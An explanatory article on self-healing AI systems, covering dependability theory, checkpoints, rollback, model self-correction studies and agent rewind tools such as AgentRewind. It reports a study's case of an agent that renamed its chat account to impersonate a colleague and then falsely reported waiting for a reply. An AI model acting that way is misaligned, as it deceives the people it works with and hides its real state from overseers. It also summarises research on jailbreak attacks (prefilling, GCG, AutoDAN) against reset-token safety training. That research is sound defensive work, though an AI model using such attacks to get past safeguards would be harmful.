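# Self-healing AI systems: self-correction, rollback to safe states, and recovery agents

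## What self-healing means and where the idea comes from

A self-healing system detects a fault in its own operation, limits the damage, returns itself or its surroundings to an acceptable state, and continues operating. Engineers developed the idea for computer networks, databases and large internet services long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. In AI, it now covers systems as varied as a language model that revises a wrong answer, a driverless car that stops when its software cannot interpret the road, and a program that restores a database after a bad change.

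Many self-healing AI systems are agents. An agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the results of the last. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs its tools, and schedules checks and recovery. The model's context is all the input available to it when it chooses the next step, including the record of its earlier steps.

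### Faults, errors and failures

Dependable computing, the field that studies when a system deserves trust, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, terms people use more or less interchangeably in conversation. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong state that the cause produces, and a failure is a visible breach of the specification, the statement of what the system should do. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the field's standard vocabulary, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to agents.

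Suppose an agent is asked to tidy a shared folder and tell a colleague when it has finished. Two spreadsheets have nearly the same name. The agent compares only the names, treats one file as a duplicate, and deletes the only current version of the budget. Then it emails the colleague to say she can work from the remaining file. The careless comparison is the fault. The error is the resulting state, in which the folder lacks the budget and the agent's context contains the false statement that the deleted file was a copy. The failure comes when the colleague opens the remaining file and finds last year's figures. Self-healing has to correct the error before it leads to the failure, or else reduce the harm the failure causes.

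*Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, counts a system as failing if it meets its specification but the specification describes the job badly. An automatic repairer that compares the system with that specification will find nothing to repair.

Repair has four steps: detect the error, diagnose the fault behind it, repair the state, and verify that the system meets its specification again. *Learning Recovery Strategies for Dynamic Self-healing in Reactive Systems* (Sanabria, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2024) instead lists monitoring, fault analysis, a decision about whether the fault is blocking, and recovery. Verification should be a separate step because a repair can itself go wrong. People in a hurry leave out diagnosis, but if the harness restores the deleted budget file and the agent still compares files by name, the agent will delete it again the next time it tidies.

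Older self-healing software depended on developers to foresee each failure state and prepare a repair for it, so it could not repair failures they had not foreseen. Sanabria and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by having a program learn its repairs from sequences of corrective actions. In a small test application, where the fault was a mouse pointer entering forbidden areas of the screen, the program detected and recovered from 55% to 92% of failures. A language model goes further because it can compose a repair that nobody wrote in advance, but nobody has tested that repair in advance either.

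### Going back and going forward

A checkpoint is a saved copy of some part of a system's state, and a rollback restores that state. If the harness copied the folder before the tidying began, a rollback brings the budget back. It doesn't undo the email, which has reached a server outside the harness's control, and someone may have read it. The recovery boundary separates the state that a rollback restores from the state that it leaves as it is. An external effect is a change outside that boundary, such as the email. The boundary depends on the deployment. Wang and colleagues contrast a test database, which an operator can reset, with a sent message, which can't be unsent. If the agent had only put its email in a drafts folder that the checkpoint covered, the rollback would have removed it.

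An agent cannot roll back external effects, so it can only respond with new actions. One option is compensation, an action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund or, in this case, a second email warning the colleague not to use the file. This does not erase the effects of the first email. She may already have passed the wrong figures on, and the correction may go unread. The agent can also replan, which means accepting what has happened and looking for another way to reach the goal, for instance by asking the colleague whether she kept her own copy of the budget. But it makes the new plan from the old context, and as long as that context describes the deleted file as a duplicate, the agent has no reason to look for it.

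Rollback can also leave the agent's context incomplete or out of date. If the checkpoint includes the context, the restored version predates the email, so the agent may send the email again and has no reason to send a correction. If the checkpoint covers only the folder, the context will still describe a deletion that has been undone.

The simplest repair is to try again. This is safe when the action is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a particular file is idempotent, unlike sending an email. A missing reply from a server also doesn't show that a request failed. Wang and colleagues point out that the server may have carried out the request and only the reply got lost.

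When no repair is available, a system can still retreat to a safe state, where it can stop or wait without causing further harm. For the tidying agent, that could mean switching to read-only access to the folder and notifying a person. Stopping leaves the task unfinished and can itself cause harm. For example, an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

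Even a low error rate can make a long task likely to fail if errors go uncorrected. If a task has N necessary steps, and each is correct with probability p independently of the others, the whole run is correct with probability p^N. Wang and colleagues calculate that at an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps. At 200 steps it is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the system catches and repairs nine in ten errors as they occur, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the chance of success over 200 steps rises to 0.999^200, or about 82%. Without repair, the model would need to make a tenth as many errors to do as well.

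This calculation assumes that every step is necessary, that one unrepaired error makes the task fail, and that the error rate stays constant. It also assumes that repair is immediate, complete and harmless. If the checker also spoils one correct step in every 200, success drops from 82% to about 30%, because correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1 and the checker has far more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

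The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, and it can fail in either direction. If errors are concentrated in a few hard runs, more of the other runs finish without errors than the formula predicts. One error can also make later errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong outputs into its history. They also cite figures for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This comparison is weaker evidence because difficult code could explain both the first failure and the later ones.

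To show what recovery does when errors persist, Wang and colleagues use a model in which a run is in one of three conditions: clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In their illustrative example, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about one run in ten has not failed after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, the figure rises to about six in ten. Without recovery, an error lasts 20 steps on average before the run fails. With recovery, it lasts a little over three steps on average and is repaired five times out of six. Slow detection therefore lets more runs fail, even when the repair itself is perfect.

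### Self-stabilization, snapshots, sagas and undo

Several ideas in the systems that now repair agents predate language models. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, asked whether a network of machines could recover from any wrong state when each machine sees only its neighbours. He divided the states of the whole network into legitimate and illegitimate ones. A self-stabilizing system reaches a legitimate state after a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in and whichever machine moves first. Later writers call this property convergence, and they use the term closure for the companion property that every move from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state. The earlier designs that Dijkstra knew lacked convergence and usually stayed in an illegitimate state forever once they entered one.

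His simplest solution is a ring of machines in which exactly one at a time should be allowed to move. Take three machines, each holding a number from 0 to 2 and able to read its left-hand neighbour's number. The first machine may move when its number equals its neighbour's, and it then adds one, going from 2 back to 0. Either of the others may move when its number differs from its neighbour's, and it then copies that number. Suppose a fault leaves the machines holding 0, 2 and 1. This state is illegitimate because the second and third machines may both move. If the second goes first, the ring holds 0, 0, 1, and if the third goes first, it holds 0, 2, 2. Either way, only one machine may now move, and that right then passes round the ring. The ring recovers without any machine detecting or diagnosing the fault. However, the guarantee of recovery requires an exact definition of a legitimate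 state, and it doesn't cover faults that corrupt the rules as well as the numbers. Closure also serves as a measure for networks of agents.

Rolling back several machines together requires a checkpoint in which their recorded states are consistent with each other. Without a shared clock, the machines cannot all record their states at the same instant. Suppose process A records its state and then sends process B a message approving a payment. B records its own state after receiving the message. The combined checkpoint shows that B received a message that A never sent. After a rollback to this checkpoint, B would act on an approval that A has no record of, and A might approve the payment again or refuse it.

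Chandy and Lamport solved this problem in 1985 in *Distributed Snapshots*. Their consistency conditions imply that B cannot have received more messages before recording its state than A sent before recording its own. After recording its state, A sends a special message, called a marker, before sending anything else. B records its state as soon as the marker arrives, if it has not already done so. Messages arrive in the order they were sent, so the payment approval arrives after the marker, and neither A's nor B's checkpoint includes it. If B recorded its state before the marker arrived, it lists any messages that arrived in between as messages in transit, so that they are not lost.

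The resulting snapshot may show a state the system was never in. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could still have reached that state from the one in which the recording began, and then gone on to the one in which it ended. The proof depends on channels that neither lose nor reorder messages, and on every process following the marker rules.

A transaction is a group of database changes that takes effect completely or not at all, and a long one can keep shorter ones waiting. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions amend the effects of the steps that did. For example, an order might reserve stock, charge a card and book a courier. If no courier is available,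 the system refunds the card and releases the stock, but other users can see the reservation and the charge in the meantime. Agent developers have adopted this pattern for actions that they cannot roll back.

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a tool that gives the people who run an email service something like a word processor's undo command. It has three steps: rewind, repair and replay. Rewind restores an old snapshot of the entire server, including the operating system. Repair lets the operator change anything, from a spam filter to the mail software. Replay then runs the users' requests again on the repaired server, so mail that a misconfigured server rejected the first time gets through. This works because a program in front of the server logs what each user asked for, such as deleting a particular message, rather than which bytes changed on the disk. Replaying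 the disk changes would write the old damage over the repair.

Replay can contradict what people have already seen, for example when a repaired spam filter removes a message that its recipient has read. The system compares the new output with a record of the old and, where they conflict, usually puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. If a message can't be delivered, the system sends the sender a provisional notice at once but typically holds back the final rejection for four hours, so that the operator has time to fix the server and deliver the message. Once the final rejection has gone out, replay will not deliver the message, because the sender may have acted on it.

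In a test with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding took just under ten minutes, most of it spent copying files so that the operator could reverse the rewind. The storage system's built-in restore, which the operator could not reverse, took eight seconds. Replay handled 8.8 requests per second, compared with a peak arrival rate of 6.7, so replaying half an hour of peak traffic would take about 23 minutes. Brown and Patterson did not test whether the tool helps operators make better repairs, leaving that to a later study with human subjects.

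### What language-model agents change

Wang and colleagues identify three differences between agents and the programs for which engineers built these methods. The first is how they repeat a request. An ordinary program that retries a payment resends the stored request, often with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server detect a repeat and avoid paying twice. An agent's model writes the request again from scratch, so the reference line may differ even if the amount is the same, and a key derived from the first wording will not match one derived from the second. Brown and Patterson's form of replay needs a fixed log of requests to rerun, but a restored agent that simply continues from its checkpoint generates new ones.

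Another difference is that an agent's state can be intact but false. A checksum can confirm that nobody has altered a stored note, but it can't detect that a summary has turned "not checked" into "verified". Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Its log was intact, but it was acting on the false belief that Alex had received the question. In Dijkstra's ring, a state can be identified as legitimate or illegitimate from its numbers. Validating an agent's context requires testing whether its statements are true, which usually means checking them against the outside world.

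Finally, agents act on services they do not control. Chandy and Lamport's snapshot method requires every process to take part, but a bank or mail provider does not take part in the agent's snapshot or roll back when the agent does. Databases that share transactions with outside parties have long had this problem. Wang and colleagues report that agent frameworks make it worse because they often keep no record of which external effects they have already released. Without that record, a framework cannot identify which payments and messages still need compensation after a restore.

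## Language models that correct or withdraw their own answers

A model self-corrects when it revises its own output or plan, with or without outside feedback. This is the smallest form of self-healing because the model only has to repair text it has just written. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An ordinary model cannot delete a token, so an answer that starts badly tends to continue badly. Some attacks on safety training exploit this by getting the model to open with a few words of agreement.

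### The reset token

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to withdraw a bad start by producing a special reset token. When a model produces this token, the serving software discards what the model has written so far and returns only what follows. When the researchers asked for a manifesto urging violent protest, an ordinary model wrote one, while the model with the reset token began with "Sure," then reset and asked the user to explain the request in a non-violent way.

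A reset rolls the model back to an empty answer. The discarded text stays in the model's context, where it can help the model write a safer replacement. A reset comes too late if the interface has already displayed the unsafe text. It also does not undo an agent's changes to files. Undoing those changes requires rolling back the agent's environment as well.

The training uses material developers often already have: a prompt, a safe answer and an unsafe answer. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples. Zhang and colleagues cut each unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier judged the fragment unsafe, then trained the model to continue from that fragment with the reset token and the safe answer. They did not train the model to produce the fragment itself, as training it to do so would have made unsafe openings more likely.

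The second stage, direct preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In one kind of pair, the preferred answer is an unsafe fragment followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the other is the full unsafe answer. Both begin with the same fragment, so training encourages the reset without encouraging the unsafe opening. To discourage needless resets, the other kind of pair has an uninterrupted safe answer as the preferred one and an answer that starts safely, resets and turns unsafe as the alternative. No pair penalized a needless reset that led to another safe answer, which may be one reason the models reset too often. After this stage, Llama-3-8B reset on 49.9% of harmful prompts, although the same model trained without resets answered only 5.2% of them unsafely.

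On 1,033 harmful prompts, the reset token cut the rate of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama and from 10.8% to 6.1% for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The second stage produced most of the gain; after the first alone, Llama reset on only 0.2% of prompts. Scores on a general helpfulness test rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma. Users sending harmful prompts waited about a second longer for the first useful word, but the models almost never reset on ordinary requests. The advantage was larger against a user who keeps trying; with ten random samples per prompt, the ordinary Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for the version with resets.

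Zhang and colleagues also tested four attacks, assuming an attacker who knows the model's weights but cannot type the reset token or change its probability directly. Forcing Llama's answer to begin with words of agreement succeeded 85.0% of the time without resets and 2.6% with them. The success rate of GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that triggers the unsafe answer, fell from 62.5% to 16.5%. They then designed an attack against their own method. It searches for a string that also keeps the reset token unlikely at every position, and if the model resets anyway, it adds the discarded text to its target and searches again. This attack succeeded 21.0% of the time.

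The most effective attack on the new model was AutoDAN, which rewrites long, handmade prompts and succeeded in 37.0% of attempts. The model reset in 84.5% of all AutoDAN attempts, so in at least a fifth of them it must have detected a problem, reset, and then written an unsafe answer anyway. A provider could prevent this by returning a fixed refusal after every reset, but false alarms would then block harmless requests.

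Restarting is wasteful if only one sentence in several pages is bad. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) instead proposed returning to any point in the answer and supplying a safe replacement. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model produces one token for the type of violation and another for how far to back up. All three methods depend on the model recognizing bad text after writing it. Zhang and colleagues expected this to be harder for errors of fact or reasoning than for unsafe content.

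### Revising without feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information about whether they were right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds.

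Huang and colleagues traced the gains reported in earlier studies to how those studies made their comparisons. Some used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so a right answer could never be changed. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. Another study compared a method that used many model calls with methods that used one or a few. When Huang and colleagues allowed nine answers per problem for each method, a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% and a simple majority vote reached 88.2%. A third study put useful instructions in the review prompt but not in the initial prompt. Once the initial prompt contained them, revision lowered the score from 81.8 to 75.1.

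Whether a second pass helps depends on how many wrong answers it fixes and how many right ones it breaks. If the initial accuracy is a, the share of wrong answers fixed is f and the share of right answers broken is b, accuracy rises only when

(1 − a) × f > a × b

If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, a second pass that fixes 30% of the 200 wrong answers gains 60 correct answers. If that pass also changes 10% of the 800 right answers to wrong ones, it loses 80, and accuracy drops from 80% to 78%. The same two rates would raise a model with 50% accuracy to 60%.

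Reitich (2026) shows in *Correction and Corruption* that, to break even, f must be 3 times b at 75% accuracy and 19 times b at 95%. At 95%, a pass that breaks more than one right answer in 19 does harm even if it fixes every wrong one. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before revision and 183 after one round. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so Reitich calculates that the revision broke between 8 and 17 right ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that the errors better models still make are harder to fix, in which case f also falls as accuracy rises.

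### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make a model fix more of its wrong answers and spoil fewer of its right ones. The accuracy of their starting model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, fell from 52.6% to 41.4% on the MATH benchmark when it revised its answers. Fine-tuning it on examples of successful revisions helped little. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, and the fine-tuned model got better at fixing those but worse at fixing its own. It also tended to leave its answers unchanged. One version, whose training examples included correct answers that stayed correct after revision, neither fixed nor spoiled any answers.

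SCoRe uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to revise its answers. The model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for correct answers. Rewarding correct answers alone doesn't teach revision, because the model can get just as much reward by improving its first answer and repeating it. SCoRe therefore begins with a stage that rewards only the second answer and penalizes first answers that drift from the original model's, so the model can increase its reward mainly by revising better.

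The next stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress, which is the second answer's reward minus the first's, multiplied by a constant. If a right answer earns 1 and the constant is 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 3 in total, two right answers earn 2, and turning a right answer into a wrong one earns −1. In principle, this favours getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. The results showed no sign of this, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus.

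After training with SCoRe, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first answer to 64.4% on the second. Most of the improvement over the original model came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 1.4% of all problems, down from 15.8%. The share of problems where the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On HumanEval, a programming test, Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe went from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second, and it corrected nearly twice the share of problems that the original model did. SCoRe needs known correct answers during training but not in use. Kumar and colleagues trained models for only one round of revision.

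### A model's own errors and the same errors from a user

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it or because it does not use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The test covered 14 open models that had not been trained to write out long reasoning before answering. On average, they were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own text. Adding "Wait" after the error cut this gap by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed.

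Tsui traces the gap to training data in which people rarely make a mistake and then correct it. Fine-tuning one Llama model on 5,306 reasoning samples that included corrections reduced the gap by 76.0%. Reasoning models showed little or no gap, and some were better at correcting their own errors.

Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results do not show how many correct answers the word "Wait" would cause models to change to wrong ones. Tsui also inserted the errors deliberately. When models were shown their own uncaught mistakes as if a user had made them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A second copy of the same model may therefore catch only a small share of the errors that the first copy missed.

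### Does the negative finding still hold?

In more recent tests, self-correction does not always lower scores. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Revision without feedback raised the models' average score on every benchmark. The gains were largest on SAT, a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds.

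Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, got more mixed results from 29 open-weight models. A second pass lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The two underlying rates differ widely between models and tasks:

| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Second accuracy | Source |
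|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 52.6% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 41.4% | Kumar and colleagues |
| The same after SCoRe | 60.0% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 64.4% | Kumar and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 73.7% | 0.0% | 93.6% | Stav and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 34.5% | Stav and colleagues |
| Mistral Large, expert-level questions | 9.5% | 9.9% | 63.2% | 12.5% | Stav and colleagues |
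| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% | Zhang |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 92.2% | Zhang |

When revising its answers, Mistral Large changed almost two-thirds of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because nine in ten of its first answers were wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus became slightly less accurate even though it changed only one in 40 of its right answers to a wrong one, but a length limit had cut off about half of its first attempts at reasoning.

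Stav and colleagues did not check whether answering again from scratch would have worked as well. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared revision with a fresh answer. On multiple-choice maths questions, revision was no better for four of five models and slightly worse for the fifth. When the models had to infer a film review's rating, revision made all five worse. The five were older models such as GPT-4o, but two GPT-5 models showed the same pattern.

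Tao and colleagues argue that revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer unless it brings in outside information. However, the people in their experiment received no new information either, and their average accuracy on the maths questions rose from 83% to 88%. A second pass also adds computation, which a model solving a SAT puzzle can use to check clauses it had not checked before.

The claim that models cannot correct their reasoning without feedback is therefore too broad for newer models. It is more accurate where the model has no easy way to check an answer, or where most first answers are already right. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reflections by reasoning models confirm an answer the model has already reached, so a long chain of reasoning is not proof that the model corrected itself.

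One response is to revise only selected answers. Zhang's 2026 study tested a small classifier that determines from the first answer whether the model should generate a second. On the yes-or-no questions, always revising lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For another model, always revising would have raised accuracy on the cause-and-effect questions from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

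### Correction guided by tests and tools

A failing test gives a model new information, and a passing test is a reason to keep the answer. Reliable tests can therefore help a model fix more of its wrong answers and change fewer of its correct answers to wrong ones.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, looked for this effect in 2,518 agent runs. After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never acknowledged the mistake in their later reasoning, and without an error message they caught it in only about one run in seven. Coding agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages revealed the mistakes. Agents working in a computer terminal usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues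 attribute the difference to feedback. They describe the comparison as directional because the samples were small, and mistakes in the terminal tasks may also have been harder to recover from.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) expresses the share of errors fixed as the chance of detecting an error multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If a checker flags 80% of errors and the model can repair 10% of those, the model fixes only 8% of all errors. Flagging errors without supplying the correct value brought little improvement, because the model had often never learned the relevant fact. Agents can also fail to use an error message that is in their context.

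Outside feedback can also do harm. Reitich gave a model 357 working programs to revise. The model broke 28 of them when working alone and 100 when it also received material from a second model. If a model writes its own tests, a faulty test can reject correct code and trigger a needless change. *ExeCRE* (2026) reduces this risk by discarding tests derived from reference programs that it scores as unreliable. Test results also stop being valid evidence once the code is edited, so *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) ties each result to the version of the program that produced it.

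Using another model to find the mistake is also difficult. Rahman and colleagues asked six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify the first mistake in failed runs. The best result was 26.8% for coding and 32.3% for terminal work. They then trained Scout, a much smaller model, on runs in which people had marked the mistakes, and used it to choose the best of several finished attempts without repairing any of them. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Every attempt must start from the same clean state, and on a live system the external effects of rejected attempts would remain.

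## Rewinding an agent's context and files together

An agent's mistake usually leaves traces in both its files and its context. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns both to the same earlier point and lets the agent try again with a note about what went wrong.

### How a rewind works

AgentRewind is an addition to the harness. It covers the agent's workspace, which is the folder of files the agent works on. At step t, the model has the context c_t and the workspace is in state s_t. The model makes a decision, usually to call a tool. The tool may change the workspace, and the harness adds the call and its result to the context. Before each decision, the harness saves a checkpoint made up of the pair

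d_t = (c_t, s_t)

It saves the files with Git, a program that records successive versions of a project. The record is stored outside the workspace, so it does not mix with any version history the project already has.

Suppose a team asks an agent to upgrade a web service whose configuration file is the only file that lists the addresses of three other servers. By step 12 the agent has upgraded the libraries, so checkpoint d_12 pairs a context that records this work with a workspace in which the configuration file is intact. The agent then runs a conversion program with the wrong option, and the program overwrites the file, deleting the addresses. For the next eight steps the agent edits the file by hand and reruns the tests, which keep failing because the agent is guessing the addresses.

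The agent decides when to rewind and how far. It calls a tool that lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, each with a summary of what the model wrote, which tools it ran and which files changed. It then calls a second tool with the checkpoint d_12 and a note that the overwrite option deletes the server addresses, so the output should go to a new file.

The harness stops the run and restores the workspace to s_12 by reversing edits, bringing back deleted files and removing new ones. It also restores the context to c_12, which contains nothing about the failed edits, and adds the note and any from earlier rewinds. Zhuang and colleagues write the result as Inject(c_12, M), where M is the set of all notes so far. The agent then decides again what to do at step 12.

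The harness reads the results of steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of rerunning them, so an email the agent sent at step 5 does not go out again. An email sent after the checkpoint, at step 15, stays sent, and the restored agent may send it again unless the agent mentioned it in the note. It may pay a bill twice for the same reason.

A rewind also does not restore running programs. If the agent started the web service at step 14, the service may still be running with the damaged settings in memory. Even inside the workspace, AgentRewind leaves .env files out of its checkpoints. Many projects keep settings in these files, and a rewind could not repair a damaged one.

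### Why restoring only one of them fails

If the harness restored only the context, the agent would be back at step 12 with a record of an intact configuration file, but the file on disk would still lack the addresses. Even with the right option, the converter would run on a damaged file. If the harness restored only the files, the addresses would be back, but the context would still describe the conversion as done. The agent might skip the conversion or try to edit lines that no longer exist.

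In Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, a known bug made the chat look reverted while the files stayed modified. A reply to the bug report *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly* on the company's forum confirmed this.

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind by switching off one part at a time. With every part on, GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% of the tasks in their benchmark. That fell to 65.9% without restoring the context, 51.2% without the note, and 43.9% without restoring the files. The same agent completed 62.2% with no rewinding at all, so restoring the context without the files was worse than not rewinding.

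Restoring both the context and the files without a note was also worse than never rewinding. One likely reason is that the model ran at temperature 0, so it picked its most probable output each time. Given the same context and files, it would tend to repeat its mistake.

### The test on MettleBench

The benchmark, MettleBench, consists of 82 long engineering tasks that Zhuang and colleagues adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 criteria, which a program checks in a fixed order. When the agent submits its work, it gets feedback only on the first criterion the work does not meet. A run succeeds when the work meets all the criteria at once and fails when five submissions in a row stop at the same criterion.

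Working in the wrong order can make a task impossible to finish. In one task, the agent must remove leaked passwords from a project's entire Git history and rescue colleagues' lost work, which survives only in old versions that no branch points to. Removing the passwords completely means purging those versions, so an agent that does this first destroys the lost work.

Zhuang and colleagues compared four strategies. In the first, the agent continued from where it was after a failed submission. In the second, it restarted with a clean workspace and an empty context, plus a record of its earlier failures. The third, safety review, worked like the first, but a small second model checked each action and blocked those it judged unsafe. The fourth was AgentRewind. The figures are averages over three runs, and progress is the share of the checklist that the agent met before the first unmet criterion.

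| Strategy | GPT-5.4, tasks completed | GPT-5.4, progress | GPT-5.4 mini, tasks completed | GPT-5.4 mini, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 81.4% | 33.7% | 64.6% |
| Restart with experience | 78.0% | 88.8% | 43.1% | 64.5% |
| Safety review | 34.1% | 54.4% | 36.2% | 64.5% |
| Rewind | 87.8% | 94.3% | 51.2% | 73.5% |

Rewinding led to about two-thirds fewer failures than continuing for GPT-5.4 and a quarter fewer for GPT-5.4 mini. Its advantage over restarting was smaller, and for GPT-5.4 mini the difference in completed tasks was not statistically significant.

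One task shows how the strategies differ. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for reading astronomical image files and then catalogue a set of images, including six deliberately broken ones that it had to leave unchanged. The continuing agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files. It made replacements that did not match the originals and finished with nine of ten criteria met. The restarting agent got the original files back each time but lost its repairs to the library, and it never met all ten criteria in 26 restarts. The rewinding agent also used the wrong setting, but it returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept its repairs and met all ten criteria.

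Some of the rewinding agent's advantage over the restarting agent may come from better notes. The rewinding agent wrote its own, while the restarting agent received notes that a program had assembled from the checker's feedback. The safety review result is weak evidence about review in general, because the reviewing model was very small and the harness blocked an action whenever the reviewer crashed or gave an unreadable answer.

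The gain from rewinding was also much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which the team did not design. GPT-5.4 completed 78.7% of its tasks by continuing, 70.8% by restarting and 83.1% by rewinding. Rewinding has more to repair on MettleBench, which requires long chains of dependent steps and often involves operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, though every MettleBench task has a solution that needs no rewinding.

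In all these tests, a checker told the agent that its work was wrong and roughly why. An agent may have no such checker outside a benchmark, and Zhuang and colleagues list the reliance on one as a limitation. Many runs still failed even with the checker. Of 50 runs that had already got stuck, 8% recovered when the agent continued and 30% when it rewound.

GPT-5.4 and its mini version are older than the best models of late 2026. A better model may get stuck less often, so rewinding would have less to fix. It may also choose checkpoints and write notes better, which would fit with GPT-5.4 gaining more than the mini version.

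### When to review, where to resume and what to keep

In AgentRewind, the agent that made the mistake must also notice it, choose the checkpoint and write the note. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates these into three decisions, each made with its own prompt to the same model.

The first decision is when to roll back. The agent can ask for a rollback, but a reviewer decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also runs on a schedule, since an agent that is going in circles may not notice. After each review that lets the agent carry on, the reviewer gives an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, and the next review comes after

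L = L_min + (1 − ρ) × (L_max − L_min)

steps. With the default range of 4 to 8, an urgency of 1 brings the next review after four steps and an urgency of 0 after eight. The reviewer's instructions tell it to refuse a rollback if the agent can fix the problem from where it is, for example by opening a cupboard before reaching into it.

To decide where to resume, the model first finds the stretch of the run that probably contains the cause. It then chooses the latest checkpoint in that stretch that doesn't contain the cause, to keep as much finished work as possible. In the configuration example, this would be d_12, because an earlier checkpoint would discard sound library upgrades.

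The third decision is what the agent should still know after a rollback. Yu and colleagues keep a memory outside the checkpoints, with separate entries for the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. It has no entry for the current state, because a rollback would make that entry false. Suppose the agent upgrading the web service had found one of the lost addresses in an old log and typed it back into the configuration file. After a rollback to a checkpoint before that edit, the log would still contain the address, but a note that the address was already in the file would be wrong.

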